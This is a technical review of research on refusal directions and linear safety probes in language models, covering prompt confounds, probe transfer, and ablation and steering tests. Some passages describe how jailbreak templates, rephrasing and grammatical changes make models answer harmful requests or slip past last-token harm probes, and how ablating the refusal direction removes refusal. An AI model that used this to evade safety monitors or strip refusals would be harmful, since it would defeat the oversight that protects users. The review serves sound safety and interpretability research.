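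Son and colleagues also tested whether shared sentence templates explained why the two kinds of refused prompt had similar activations. They concluded that templates did not, because the two kinds of safe version were even more similar, with a cosine of 0.94 against 0.90 in Llama-3-8B. But this result doesn't rule out templates, which would also make the safe versions at least as similar as the refused prompts. Subtracting each safe version from its refused partner is a better safeguard, because it cancels most of the shared template. The two average differences still had cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar.

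Matching safe and unsafe prompts closely does not always change the direction much. The forum post *Single Direction vs Low-Rank Refusal in Small LLMs* compared generic safe and unsafe prompts with 1,000 closely matched pairs written by a language model. In one pair, the unsafe prompt was about causing a severe allergic reaction through a meal, and the safe prompt was about cooking safely for a person with allergies. On Qwen-1.8B-Chat, the two datasets gave similar directions and similar effects on refusal, possibly because the generic prompts covered enough topics for most topic differences to average out. Results from one small model aren't enough to show whether this similarity is typical.

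Different sets of unsafe prompts can also give directions with different effects. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted 11 refusal directions from different groups of prompts. Adding any of them made models refuse, but the most common style of refusal depended on the direction.

### Chat templates and Nakamura's four matrices

Formatting is a confound when researchers compare a safety-trained model with its base model. The trained model normally receives its prompts in a chat template, while the base model receives plain text, so subtracting one model's activation from the other's mixes the effect of training with the effect of the template. This confound doesn't arise when all the prompts go through one model in the same chat template.

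Nakamura measured how much this matters by comparing the before-and-after matrix with three variants, using the same harmful requests and harmless control prompts. Write $h_T$ for an activation in the trained model and $h_B$ for one in the base model, with a superscript for the format. The four matrices have these rows:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{naive:} \quad & h_T^{\text{chat}}(x) - h_B^{\text{raw}}(x) \\
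\text{template-matched:} \quad & h_T^{\text{chat}}(x) - h_B^{\text{chat}}(x) \\
\text{trained model only:} \quad & h_T^{\text{chat}}(x) - h_T^{\text{raw}}(x) \\
\text{difference-in-differences:} \quad & \left[h_T^{\text{chat}}(x) - h_B^{\text{chat}}(x)\right] - \text{the average of this difference on the controls}
\end{aligned}
$$

A line of algebra shows what is wrong with the naive matrix:

$$h_T^{\text{chat}} - h_B^{\text{raw}} = \left(h_T^{\text{chat}} - h_B^{\text{chat}}\right) + \left(h_B^{\text{chat}} - h_B^{\text{raw}}\right)$$

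The second bracket is the template's effect on the base model, which is unrelated to safety training and varies between prompts. One likely reason for the variation is that Nakamura reads the activation at the last token. In plain text, that token is the end of the request, which differs between prompts, while a chat template normally ends with the same token.

The table gives each matrix's effective rank at the 95% threshold and the cosine between its first singular vector and the refusal direction, both averaged over layers. Nakamura reports the ranks as fractions of the activation's dimension, and the table converts them to whole numbers.

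| Matrix | Effective rank: Llama, Gemma, Qwen | Cosine: Llama, Gemma, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 46, 34, 34 | 0.32, 0.37, 0.18 |
| Template-matched | 12, 17, 16 | 0.34, 0.39, 0.18 |
| Trained model only | 54, 60, 40 | not given |
| Difference-in-differences | 41, 43, 59 | 0.77, 0.86, 0.50 |

Using unmatched templates made the effective rank 3.9 times as high for Llama, 2.0 times for Gemma and 2.2 times for Qwen. A researcher who used the unmatched matrix would conclude that safety training had changed the activations in two to four times as many directions as the matched comparison shows.

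Matching the templates barely changed the cosines, however, because it doesn't remove the changes that harmful and harmless prompts share. Some of these changes arise because only the trained model was trained on the template. Suppose training moves the activations by (10, 1) on harmful prompts and by (10, 0) on harmless ones. The harmful shift is almost entirely the shared part, so its cosine with the safety-specific direction (0, 1) is only 0.10. Subtracting the harmless shift leaves exactly (0, 1).

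The same subtraction removes most of the dominant average shift, so the effective rank rises again in the last row. Full centring also removes the average shift specific to harmful prompts, which raises the effective rank further, to between 76 and 80.

Difference-in-differences removes only what the two sets of prompts share. Nakamura's harmful prompts ask for harmful behavior and the controls ask for facts, so the two sets may still differ in topic and grammatical form. The higher cosines cannot rule out an effect of these differences, because Nakamura computed the refusal direction from the same two sets. Any confound in the prompts would affect both directions and make them more similar.

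Nakamura also built template-matched matrices for contrasts unrelated to safety in Llama and Gemma. English versus French gave effective ranks of about 32 to 33 in Llama and 31 to 37 in Gemma, and questions versus statements gave 35 in Llama and 32 in Gemma. These ranks are two to three times those for safety, but still far smaller than the models' activation dimensions of 4,096 and 3,584. The harmless controls alone gave about 24 in Llama, 34 in Gemma and 18 in Qwen. A low rank therefore doesn't show that a subspace is related to safety, and Nakamura relies on ablation to show that it is.

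### Grammatical form

Requests tend to be commands or questions, while other text is mostly statements. If one set of prompts contains more commands than the other, the extracted direction will partly separate commands from statements.

A forum post describes an experiment that tested this on nine models, from the 82-million-parameter DistilGPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B. Its direction was the first principal component of the differences between 15 pairs of short phrases, such as "I can't" and "Of course", rather than a contrast between prompts. The author then wrote 20 groups of four sentences, one for each combination of harmful or neutral content and command or statement form, and projected all 80 onto the direction.

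The author measured the effect of each factor with partial eta squared, the variance due to that factor divided by the sum of that variance and the unexplained variance:

$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{factor}}}{SS_{\text{factor}} + SS_{\text{error}}}$$

Averaged over the nine models, the value was 0.638 for grammatical form and 0.083 for content. In 77% of the groups, the neutral version scored higher than the harmful version on the supposed refusal direction. Grammatical form still had the much larger value, 0.613 against 0.006 for content, when a new direction was extracted from pairs of commands that differed only in content.

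The experiment is much too weak to support the author's conclusion that the refusal direction is about grammar and not danger. The author built the direction from only fifteen pairs of stock phrases, which were openings of replies, not requests, so it may have little in common with the one that Arditi and colleagues found at the end of a prompt. The test sentences also favored grammatical form, because changing the content replaced about one word, while changing a command into a statement rewrote most of the sentence. Since the experiment averaged activations over all the tokens, a change to one word would have had much less influence on the score. The experiment does show that a direction built from a plausible contrast can mostly measure something other than the intended concept.

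In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) provide much stronger evidence that grammatical form affects refusal itself. They rewrote 100 harmful commands and 100 harmless lookalikes in seven other forms and tested 16 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They counted a request as answered if the model gave harmful content in at least one of ten attempts. Switching from the original commands to the least safe form raised the share of requests answered by 15 to 71 percentage points, depending on the model.

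The models' activations still contained information about harm. Klerings and colleagues trained a simple probe on commands alone, using the average harmful and average harmless activations. Its accuracy stayed near 70% on every other form, where guessing would give 50%. Changing the form therefore had a large effect on refusal but little on the probe's accuracy.

To find the cause, they strengthened an internal feature associated with commands in Gemma-2 2B. The model then refused every harmful request it had previously answered when not phrased as a command. Strengthening random features had this effect only 18% of the time. Strengthening the command feature also made the model refuse about half to two-thirds of the harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones and that it had previously answered. But weakening the feature on harmful commands led to harmful answers in only 8% of cases, so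 refusal does not depend on grammar alone.

Whether to match the safe and unsafe prompts for grammatical form therefore depends on the aim. Matching removes a confound when the aim is to find how a model represents harmfulness, but it hides a relevant factor when the aim is to find everything that makes the model refuse. Klerings and colleagues traced the dependence on form to safety and instruction training data that consisted largely of commands. Training on more varied forms reduced the worst harmful-answer rate from 85% to 8%, so the dependence comes from the data and need not be present in every model.

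### Separating prompts with an untrained model

Confounds can separate harmful from harmless prompts even when a model has barely been trained. One study extracted a difference in means between the two kinds of prompts at each of 39 training checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. It used up to 1,000 harmful prompts in each of seven categories, such as violence and privacy violation, and took the harmless prompts from Alpaca. On new prompts from the same sources, the AUROC was already about 0.9 or higher at the earliest checkpoints, including near initialization, when the weights are still essentially random.

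A random network hasn't learned that violence is harmful, but it gives different words different vectors, so two sets of prompts with different vocabularies will have different average activations. The researchers suspected that their directions reflected these differences in vocabulary. To test this, they had a language model rewrite the test prompts in other words with the same meaning. The early AUROC fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 in some categories but stayed near the maximum for violence and privacy.

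They then used two versions of a test set from *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025). In one version, the safe prompts were copies of the harmful ones with the dangerous content replaced and the sentence structure kept. The AUROC now started near chance and rose over training, as expected if the model were gradually learning about harm. In the other version, a language model had also reworded the safe prompts, so their structure no longer matched the harmful ones. High scores reappeared early in training, which suggests that sentence structure can serve as a shortcut, as vocabulary can.

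A high AUROC on prompts from the original sources is poor evidence that a model represents harm, since an untrained network can score almost as high. The fully trained model may still represent harm, because its directions separated the rewritten prompts well.

### Checks on the contrast prompts

The simplest check is to give every model the same formatting. *As a Language Model* (2026) goes further by running base and instruction-tuned models both with and without the chat template, which separates the effect of the weights from that of the format.

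Even a one-character difference between safe and unsafe prompts can matter. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) found that every harmful prompt from AdvBench ended with a full stop, while only 0.1% of the Alpaca prompts had any final punctuation. A classifier using only the last character separated the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99, so Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation from every prompt before extracting directions. Researchers can look for similar problems by trying to predict the label from length, punctuation or word counts alone. If any of these predicts it well, they can balance the sets or write matched pairs, then check that the model refuses the unsafe prompt in each pair and answers the safe one.

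The next check is whether the direction works on prompts from sources not used to extract it. Llorente-Saguer extracted directions using 100 prompts from AdvBench and 100 from Alpaca, and kept two other harmful benchmarks and a set of harmless lookalikes only for testing. Averaged over 12 small models, the AUROC was 0.99 on new AdvBench and Alpaca prompts, 0.96 when the harmful prompts came from either of the other benchmarks, and about 0.98 when those harmful prompts were compared with the lookalikes. Wang and colleagues found much larger drops for probes trained on other datasets, and attributed the drops to phrasing and trigger words.

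Testing on prompts from a new source only reveals confounds that the new source doesn't share with the old one. All of Llorente-Saguer's prompts were single requests in cleanly formatted English, so a direction that depended on this style could still pass. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder test that changes the confound directly. In the training data, a prompt's style, such as a direct request or a role-play, strongly predicts its label. In the test data, this link is weaker, absent or reversed. A direction that depends on style will then do worse, and may rank harmless prompts above harmful ones.

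A direction can fail such a test even if it was not picking up a confound. Karlekar and colleagues point out that a model may represent the same concept differently in different contexts, so they fit one direction shared by all contexts and a separate correction for each context, at right angles to the shared direction. Across refusal, toxicity and grammatical number, this method classified prompts more accurately under the changed conditions than a single direction did.

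## What does a linear probe on the subspace show?

A linear probe tests whether an activation's position within the subspace is enough to predict an individual prompt's label, such as harmful or harmless. It may not be enough, even when the subspace captures most of the average difference between unsafe and safe prompts.

### The test and its baselines

Let the columns of a matrix $V$ be the $k$ unit directions that span the subspace, at right angles to each other. For each activation $x$, the researcher keeps only $k$ coordinates,

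$$z = V^\top x = (v_1 \cdot x, \dots, v_k \cdot x),$$

and fits a logistic classifier to the training prompts:

$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid x) = \sigma(w \cdot z + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

The researcher then scores held-out prompts, which were not used to find the subspace or fit the weights. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If $k = 1$, the classifier only rescales the projection onto the direction, so the projection itself has the same AUROC when its sign is chosen so that unsafe prompts tend to score higher.

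The AUROC needs three comparisons:

| Comparison | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Probe on the full activation | How much readable information lies outside the subspace |
| Probe on $k$ random directions | Whether any $k$ directions would do as well |
| Classifier that sees only the words | Whether the activations add anything to the text |

If the subspace probe does as well as the full probe, the subspace is enough to read the label. With few training prompts, the subspace probe may do better, because the full probe has thousands of weights to fit.

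A large subspace can score well even if its directions are no better than random ones, because random directions also score higher as $k$ grows. Suppose the scores in each class are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and the class means are $s$ standard deviations apart. The AUROC is then $\Phi(s/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If activations vary equally in all 4,096 dimensions, $k$ random directions reduce the separation to about $s\sqrt{k/4096}$. For $s = 10$, four random directions would give an AUROC of about 0.59, and 256 would give about 0.96.

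A subspace that is sufficient for a probe may still play no part in the model's behavior. In one experiment from the forum post *a necessity check for linear safety probes*, removing a direction that detected refusal well did not reduce refusal.

### One direction in 12 small models

Llorente-Saguer tested 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. They come from four families, each with a base model, an instruction-tuned version and a version whose weights were altered to remove the refusal direction. Llorente-Saguer used max-pooling, which takes the largest value of each number in the activation across all tokens in the prompt, rather than reading the activation at a single token.

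The fitting started from the difference in means of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. It then adjusted the direction $w$ to maximize a smooth version of the AUROC:

$$\hat{U}(w) = \frac{1}{n_u n_s}\sum_{i=1}^{n_u}\sum_{j=1}^{n_s} \sigma\big(w \cdot (x_i^{\text{unsafe}} - x_j^{\text{safe}})\big)$$

Each term is close to 1 when unsafe prompt $i$ scores well above safe prompt $j$, so the average approximates the share of pairs in which the unsafe prompt scores higher. The mean AUROC over the 12 models was 0.982 (range 0.970 to 0.991). The plain difference in means reached 0.975, so the adjustment added little.

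Probe scores for the versions with refusal removed were within 0.003 of those for their instruction-tuned counterparts, and scores for the base models were also close. A probe can therefore predict the label from the activations of a model that no longer refuses.

A random direction, the first principal component of the harmless prompts and two other simple baselines all scored below 0.78. None of these baselines learned from the words of labelled prompts, so the comparison doesn't show how close a word-counting classifier could come to 0.982.

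Classifiers with high AUROCs can also differ widely in how many harmful prompts they catch at a low false-positive rate. At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, the adjusted direction caught 80% of harmful ones and the difference in means caught 71%, although their AUROCs differed by only 0.007. ShieldGemma, a separate safety classifier with 9 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.939 but caught only 30%.

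The direction also depended on how Llorente-Saguer read the activations. In the four instruction-tuned models, the direction from max-pooled activations was about 73° from the difference in means at the last token of the chat template. Each direction still had an AUROC of at least 0.91 on activations read the other way.

Llorente-Saguer tested what else was readable by removing the difference in means and fitting a new direction to the rest. The mean AUROC fell to 0.598 with max-pooling on plain text, but only to 0.780 at the last token of the chat template, so the last token held readable information outside the difference in means.

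*The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) instead measured the rank of the weight vectors from a set of probes. One direction accounted for at least 95% of the vectors' total squared size at all but one layer. When the researchers retrained the probes at right angles to the originals, the new weight vectors also lay mostly along one direction. So a low rank among probes doesn't establish that there is only one direction to find.

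### Reusing a probe on a related model

Developers often train several models from the same base model, so one probe might work on all of them. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. He applied each probe unchanged to two models derived from its base model: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model trained on text written by DeepSeek-R1.

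The training prompts came from XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. Many of the safe prompts contain alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?", and the unsafe ones use similar words. Tsatsos tested each probe on types of prompt that he had left out of its training.

The difference in means between unsafe and safe prompts rotated by 17° to 35° from base model to successor, but the AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027, from starting values of 0.878 to 0.931. Geometry partly explains why the AUROC changed so little. If both classes form round clouds of equal size, a rotation by $\theta$ leaves a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the separation along the old direction. A 35° rotation leaves 82%, which would lower an AUROC of 0.93 only to about 0.89.

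The probes did better than this on the reasoning models, where they kept 88% to 98% of the separation. The clouds of points are probably not round, and a probe's score doesn't change when a point moves at right angles to the probe's weights.

Larger rotations can hurt detection more. In the Gemma-3 family, Llorente-Saguer found a 73° rotation between the base and instruction-tuned models. Reusing the base model's direction lowered the AUROC from 0.979 to 0.922 and the share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false-alarm rate from 75% to 18%.

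Tsatsos drew on control tasks to test whether the rotation was specific to safety. Hewitt and Liang introduced these tasks in 2019 for probes of grammar because they worried that a probe could memorize answers instead of reading them from the activations. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe could reach high accuracy on this task only by memorizing the labels, so they judged probes by how much better they did on the real task than on the control task.

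This design doesn't carry over directly to whole prompts. The same word appears in both training and test sentences, but a prompt is normally in only one of the two sets, so memorizing random prompt labels would not help a probe on held-out prompts. The control label has to be assigned to something that recurs across prompts, such as topic or length.

Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, including the 35 ways of splitting eight groups of prompts into two sets of four. In the reasoning models, these directions rotated about as much as the safety direction. The controls explain the rotation, but they don't test whether the probe relied on the wrong cues.

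### Words alone and prompts that sound harmful

Tsatsos addressed that problem with classifiers that used only the text. The best of them, which counted short sequences of characters, had an AUROC of 0.728 on XSTest, compared with 0.878 to 0.931 for the probes. The activations therefore contained information that simple counting did not capture.

The advantage was less consistent on OR-Bench, a separate benchmark of over-refusal. The text classifier reached 0.640 and the four probes 0.669, 0.702, 0.747 and 0.840. At their default threshold, the probes flagged the following shares of each kind of prompt:

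| Kind of prompt | Share flagged as unsafe |
|---|---|
| Toxic | 59–81% |
| Harmless but harmful-sounding | 29–42% |
| Ordinary instructions | 0–3% |

The probes partly responded to how harmful a prompt sounded. Changing the threshold would not fix this, because a higher one would flag fewer harmless prompts but also miss more toxic ones. Thresholds also didn't transfer well between datasets. One that caught 90% of unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. Some of the apparent errors may come from OR-Bench's labels, which are moderation verdicts.

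On prompts from the training sources, Wang and colleagues found that probes had an even smaller advantage over a basic classifier that counted words and short phrases. The probes exceeded 98% accuracy, and the classifier usually exceeded 95%. On harmful prompts from two new sources, the probes' accuracy fell to between 0% and 43%.

A figure near 0% means that the probe classified almost every harmful prompt as safe. This is worse than random guessing and suggests that the probe relied on a misleading cue, which may have been grammatical form. The safe training prompts were instructions from Alpaca, while one of the harmful training sets, ForbiddenQuestions, consisted of questions. A probe that learned to treat instructions as safe would fail on AdvBench, whose harmful prompts are also instructions.

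The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of Wang and colleagues' harmless copies of harmful prompts, which keep the original sentence structure. Accuracy rose to between 83% and 100% when the copies were reworded, so the original phrasing had caused most of the errors.

In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) repeated the comparison on 15 models with reworded and disguised prompts. One of their probes, Latent Guard, scores each layer's activation by whether it points more toward the average for harmful prompts or for harmless ones, then averages the scores over all layers. On activations from the end of the request, it ranked prompts less accurately than a word-based classifier in every model. Logistic probes did better, but only about as well as classifiers trained on the output of a separate, general-purpose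 text-embedding model. The probes therefore gave no evidence that the language model contains special information about harm.

In contrast, Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) report in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction in Language Models* that a simple linear classifier at one well-chosen layer is more robust than conventional safeguards. They tested it in several domains and 16 languages other than English. The two findings need not conflict, because a probe can beat a particular safeguard without beating a text classifier trained on the same examples.

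### Probes that read only the last token

The last token can draw on the whole prompt, but its activation may not encode every part in a form that the probe can detect. To test this, Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, trained probes for three models only on plain harmful and harmless prompts, then placed harmful requests inside jailbreak templates, which add text such as role-play instructions.

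The table compares the last-token probes with a second method that follows the activations across the user's text. Harmless prompts are from XSTest.

| Model | Plain requests caught, last token | Wrapped requests caught, last token | Wrapped requests caught, whole sequence | Harmless prompts flagged, last token | Harmless prompts flagged, whole sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.0% | 72.2% | 98.1% | 23.0% | 9.5% |
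| Mistral-7B | 94.6% | 86.9% | 97.0% | 32.5% | 15.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 95.0% | 63.6% | 97.0% | 36.0% | 6.0% |

The requests were the same in both conditions, so the wrapping caused the misses. Doda could locate the original request in 279 of the missed prompts. In all 279, the same probe gave a high score somewhere within the request, but the score had dropped by the last token.

Taking the highest score from any token caught every wrapped request but also flagged every XSTest prompt, so it is not a solution. Doda's probe was trained only on last tokens, which made its scores on other tokens unreliable. Llorente-Saguer had more success with max-pooling because he fitted the direction to the pooled activations.

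Doda also measured which directions the probes could detect. Each probe first reduced the activation to 64 numbers, so it could not detect anything outside a subspace of at most 64 dimensions. That subspace contained 9% to 13% of the squared length of the difference between plain harmful and harmless prompts, but only 2.4% to 3.5% for the difference between missed jailbreaks and harmless prompts. A random 64-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space would contain 1.6% on average. Widening the probe to 1,024 numbers helped slightly on two models and hurt on the third, so capacity was not the main problem.

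The whole-sequence method reduces each token's activation to 64 principal components. It then compares how well two statistical models predict the sequence, one fitted to harmful prompts and the other to harmless ones:

$$s = \frac{1}{T}\left[\log p_{\text{harmful}}(z_1,\dots,z_T) - \log p_{\text{harmless}}(z_1,\dots,z_T)\right]$$

Dividing by the number of tokens, $T$, only partly corrects for length. Wrapped prompts are longer than typical XSTest prompts, and Doda leaves tests that control for length to future work. The method's success shows that some usable information lies outside the last token, but part of the score could reflect the wrapping rather than the request.

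### Harmful prompts, refusals and unsafe answers

Probe studies predict different labels under similar names, such as "safety":

| Label | What it describes | Usual source |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt is harmful | The request | The dataset or human annotators |
| The model will refuse | One model's behavior on the request | That model's reply |
| The answer is unsafe | The text of a reply | Human annotators or a model judge |

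In a successful jailbreak, the prompt is harmful, the model doesn't refuse and the answer is unsafe. In over-refusal, the prompt is harmless, the model refuses and the answer is safe. On ordinary prompts, the labels for prompt harmfulness, refusal and answer safety mostly agree, so a probe trained on one label can appear to predict another.

Mishra and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal by using disagreements between models. Take the prompts that model A refuses and model B answers, or the reverse. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the AUROC with which A's probe predicts A's refusals on these prompts, and let $\pi_{BA}$ be the same for B. Then

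$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1.$$

$\Pi_{AB}$ is zero if both probes rank the prompts identically. The two models' refusal labels are opposites, so an AUROC of 0.7 for A would then mean 0.3 for B. $\Pi_{AB}$ is positive if each probe follows its own model's behavior. Ranking the prompts by each model's own probability of opening its reply with a refusal word gave a $\Pi_{AB}$ of about 0.45 to 0.49.

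The probes' scores were largely independent of whether each model refused when taken at the last token of the request, but they tracked refusal at the last template token, just before the reply. A probe at that later token may be a poor check on the model, since a jailbreak that prevents refusal can also lower the probe's score.

Mishra and colleagues also compared this later reading with refusal as a way to detect harmful prompts. They set its threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused. At that threshold, it flagged 44% of harmful prompts, while the model refused 32%. Some of the gap came from replies that hedged or refused in unusual words, which their phrase-matching method had counted as answers.

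Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, report much worse results for the difference in means, with an AUROC of 0.546 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.453 on Qwen3-8B, both close to guessing. But the task was to separate benign prompts from harmful prompts that the model had refused. It left out harmful prompts that the model had answered, which made up 27% of the total for Gemma and 23% for Qwen. A language model judge assigned the labels after seeing each model's replies to 86,157 prompts.

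This label depends on both the request and the model's behavior. Both models received the same prompts, yet the judge labelled 43,095 benign for Gemma and 34,340 for Qwen. A label based on the request alone would have given equal counts. Gemma-2-2B is a base model, which seldom refuses explicitly, so many of its "refusals" were replies that drifted into unrelated text.

The prompts were also harder, since they came from WildJailbreak, which includes harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks. So the near-chance results don't contradict Llorente-Saguer's study, where the difference in means reached 0.975 at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

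They also do not show that the activations lacked the information. A probe on Swain and Dutta's own measures, computed from 50 internal features, reached 0.788 on Gemma and 0.719 on Qwen. The Qwen comparison needs some caution, because a trained probe on the raw values of all the active features scored only 0.421, which is worse than guessing. That should not happen on held-out prompts from the same source, so there may have been a problem with the data or the fitting.

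Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, studied the separate question of whether an answer is unsafe, using two collections of human-labelled replies. The main tests used only prompts or pairs with both a safe and an unsafe reply, so recognizing the prompt could not reveal the label. The activations and embeddings came from four models that read the finished replies. The results therefore show how well the text of a reply can be classified, not whether a model's activations predict what it is about to write.

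| Method | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the average safe reply | 0.509–0.545 | 0.457–0.501 |
| Length of the reply | 0.529 | 0.595 |
| Twelve features of writing style | 0.561 | 0.640 |
| Difference in means | 0.588–0.622 | 0.668–0.738 |
| Trained linear classifier | 0.632–0.695 | 0.733–0.843 |

The difference in means had far lower AUROCs than it did for harmful prompts, and on BeaverTails its AUROC was not far above the score for style alone. Similarity to the average safe reply did no better than guessing, because safe and unsafe replies to the same prompt share a topic, so their averages point in nearly the same direction. Subtracting one average from the other removes the shared part.

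## What do ablation and addition prove about a direction?

Researchers test whether a model uses the information a probe can read by changing the activation while the model runs and measuring how often it refuses. They can remove the part of the activation that lies along a direction (ablation) or push the activation further along it (activation addition).

### The two interventions

For a unit direction $\hat{r}$, ablation subtracts the projection:

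$$x' = x - \hat{r}(\hat{r} \cdot x)$$

For $k$ unit directions at right angles to each other, stored as the columns of a matrix $U$, it subtracts the projection onto the whole subspace:

$$x' = x - UU^\top x$$

The directions must be at right angles, because the second formula would otherwise subtract any overlap between them more than once. Addition moves the activation by a chosen amount $a$:

$$x' = x + a\,\hat{r}$$

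In the two-number example from earlier, the unsafe average was (4, 5), the safe average was (1, 1) and $\hat{r}$ was (0.6, 0.8). Adding $5\hat{r} = (3, 4)$ to the safe average turns it into the unsafe one. Ablation moves both averages to the same point. Addition shifts every activation equally, so prompts still differ along the direction. Ablation subtracts a different amount from each prompt's activation, leaving all of them at zero along the direction.

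Arditi and colleagues ablated their direction at every layer and token, but added it at only one layer. Ablating at every layer prevents later layers from writing the direction back into the residual stream, as they can after ablation at a single layer.

### Reading a label, causing refusal and being needed for it

| Test | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Projection or probe | Unsafe and safe prompts get different scores | The label is readable along the direction |
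| Addition | The model refuses harmless prompts | The direction can cause refusal (causal sufficiency) |
| Ablation | The model stops refusing harmful prompts | Refusal depends on the direction (necessity) |

A direction can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose later layers compute a score $g \cdot x$ that determines whether the model refuses. Addition changes the score by $a(\hat{r} \cdot g)$, and ablation changes it by $-(\hat{r} \cdot x)(\hat{r} \cdot g)$. If $\hat{r}$ is at right angles to $g$, neither intervention affects the score, however well the direction separates the prompts. If $\hat{r}$ and $g$ overlap even slightly, addition can cause refusal, because the researcher can keep increasing $a$. Ablation may still have little effect, because it removes only the existing component $\hat{r} \cdot x$, which may be close to zero.

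Addition therefore does little to identify the direction that the model uses. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) tested a difference-in-means direction that made Qwen3-14B less likely to agree with a user's false claims. It compared this direction with 960 others, scaling each so that all of them disturbed the model's output on neutral prompts about equally. Directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the original had 73% of its effect, and those with a similarity of about 0.5 had 85%.

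Random directions had, on average, 26.5% of the original direction's effect. They point away from the original as often as toward it, so this average probably reflects the effect of disturbing the model in any direction. The original direction did matter, since reversing it had an opposite effect that was nearly as large. These measurements cover one behavior at one layer of one model.

### Transplanting the subspace, and a possible illusion

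Addition can push an activation to values that it never takes in normal use. A stricter test of sufficiency uses only values from real prompts. One version keeps each prompt's own component in the subspace and replaces everything else with the average activation $\bar{x}$:

$$x' = UU^\top x + (I - UU^\top)\,\bar{x}$$

If the model still refuses the harmful prompts and answers the harmless ones, the subspace is enough for that decision. The other version transplants the component from prompt A into prompt B:

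$$x_B' = x_B + UU^\top(x_A - x_B)$$

If A is harmful, B is harmless and the model now refuses B, the transplanted component was enough to cause the refusal.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a transplant can succeed along a direction that the model does not normally use. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

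$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$$

Only the third unit carries the number to the output. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero.

Transplanting the component along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ from the input 5 into the input 1 changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This doesn't show that $v$ carried the input, though it looks that way, because the transplant turned a difference in the first unit, which doesn't affect the output, into a change in the second, which does.

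Makelov and colleagues add that the same reasoning applies to ablation. Removing $v$ from (1, 0, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls to zero. A researcher might conclude that the network depends on $v$, even though the third unit still has its original value.

They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model completes sentences in which two named people go somewhere and one of them then gives something to the other. The correct ending is the name that appeared only once. They searched for a direction that encodes the order of the names, first inside an MLP and then in the residual stream. The table shows how much each transplant reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where 100% means the preference disappeared and anything higher means it reversed.

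| What they transplanted | Inside the MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| The direction without its ignored part | 14% | 128% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |

For the MLP, the ignored part is what the layer's output matrix discards. For the residual stream, it is what the three attention heads most responsible for the task do not use. The ignored part produced most of the effect in the MLP but not in the residual stream.

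Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream less prone to the illusion, because everything earlier layers contribute at a token must pass through it. They also found no direction there that left all later components unaffected. This is somewhat reassuring for refusal directions, which usually come from the residual stream.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard these cases as facts about how networks represent information. They show that the toy network's third unit fails the test of removing the ignored part, even though it does carry the number. The part that remains transmits only 20% of the change from 1 to 5.

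That figure depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, it transmits the whole change, but so does the corresponding part of $v$. The test can't identify the right direction in the toy network with or without rescaling. This supports Wu and colleagues on this example but doesn't settle the GPT-2 case.

They also interpret the MLP transplant as a failure to find anything, because it changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components can share a task, so one that closes half the gap between two answers still matters. In refusal experiments, it is safest to report changes in both the probabilities and the actual replies.

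### If refusal falls

An ablation may reduce refusal simply because it damages the model. The usual control is to ablate random subspaces of the same rank at the same layers. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used this control in *Amnesic Probing*, a precursor to today's refusal experiments. They removed grammatical properties from the activations of BERT, an earlier language model, and measured how accurately it still predicted words.

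| Property | Directions removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Removing random directions produces almost all of the drop in the first row, so that drop is weaker evidence of use than it looks. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, and removing any 738 of them ruins performance. The second row is more convincing because random removal did much less harm.

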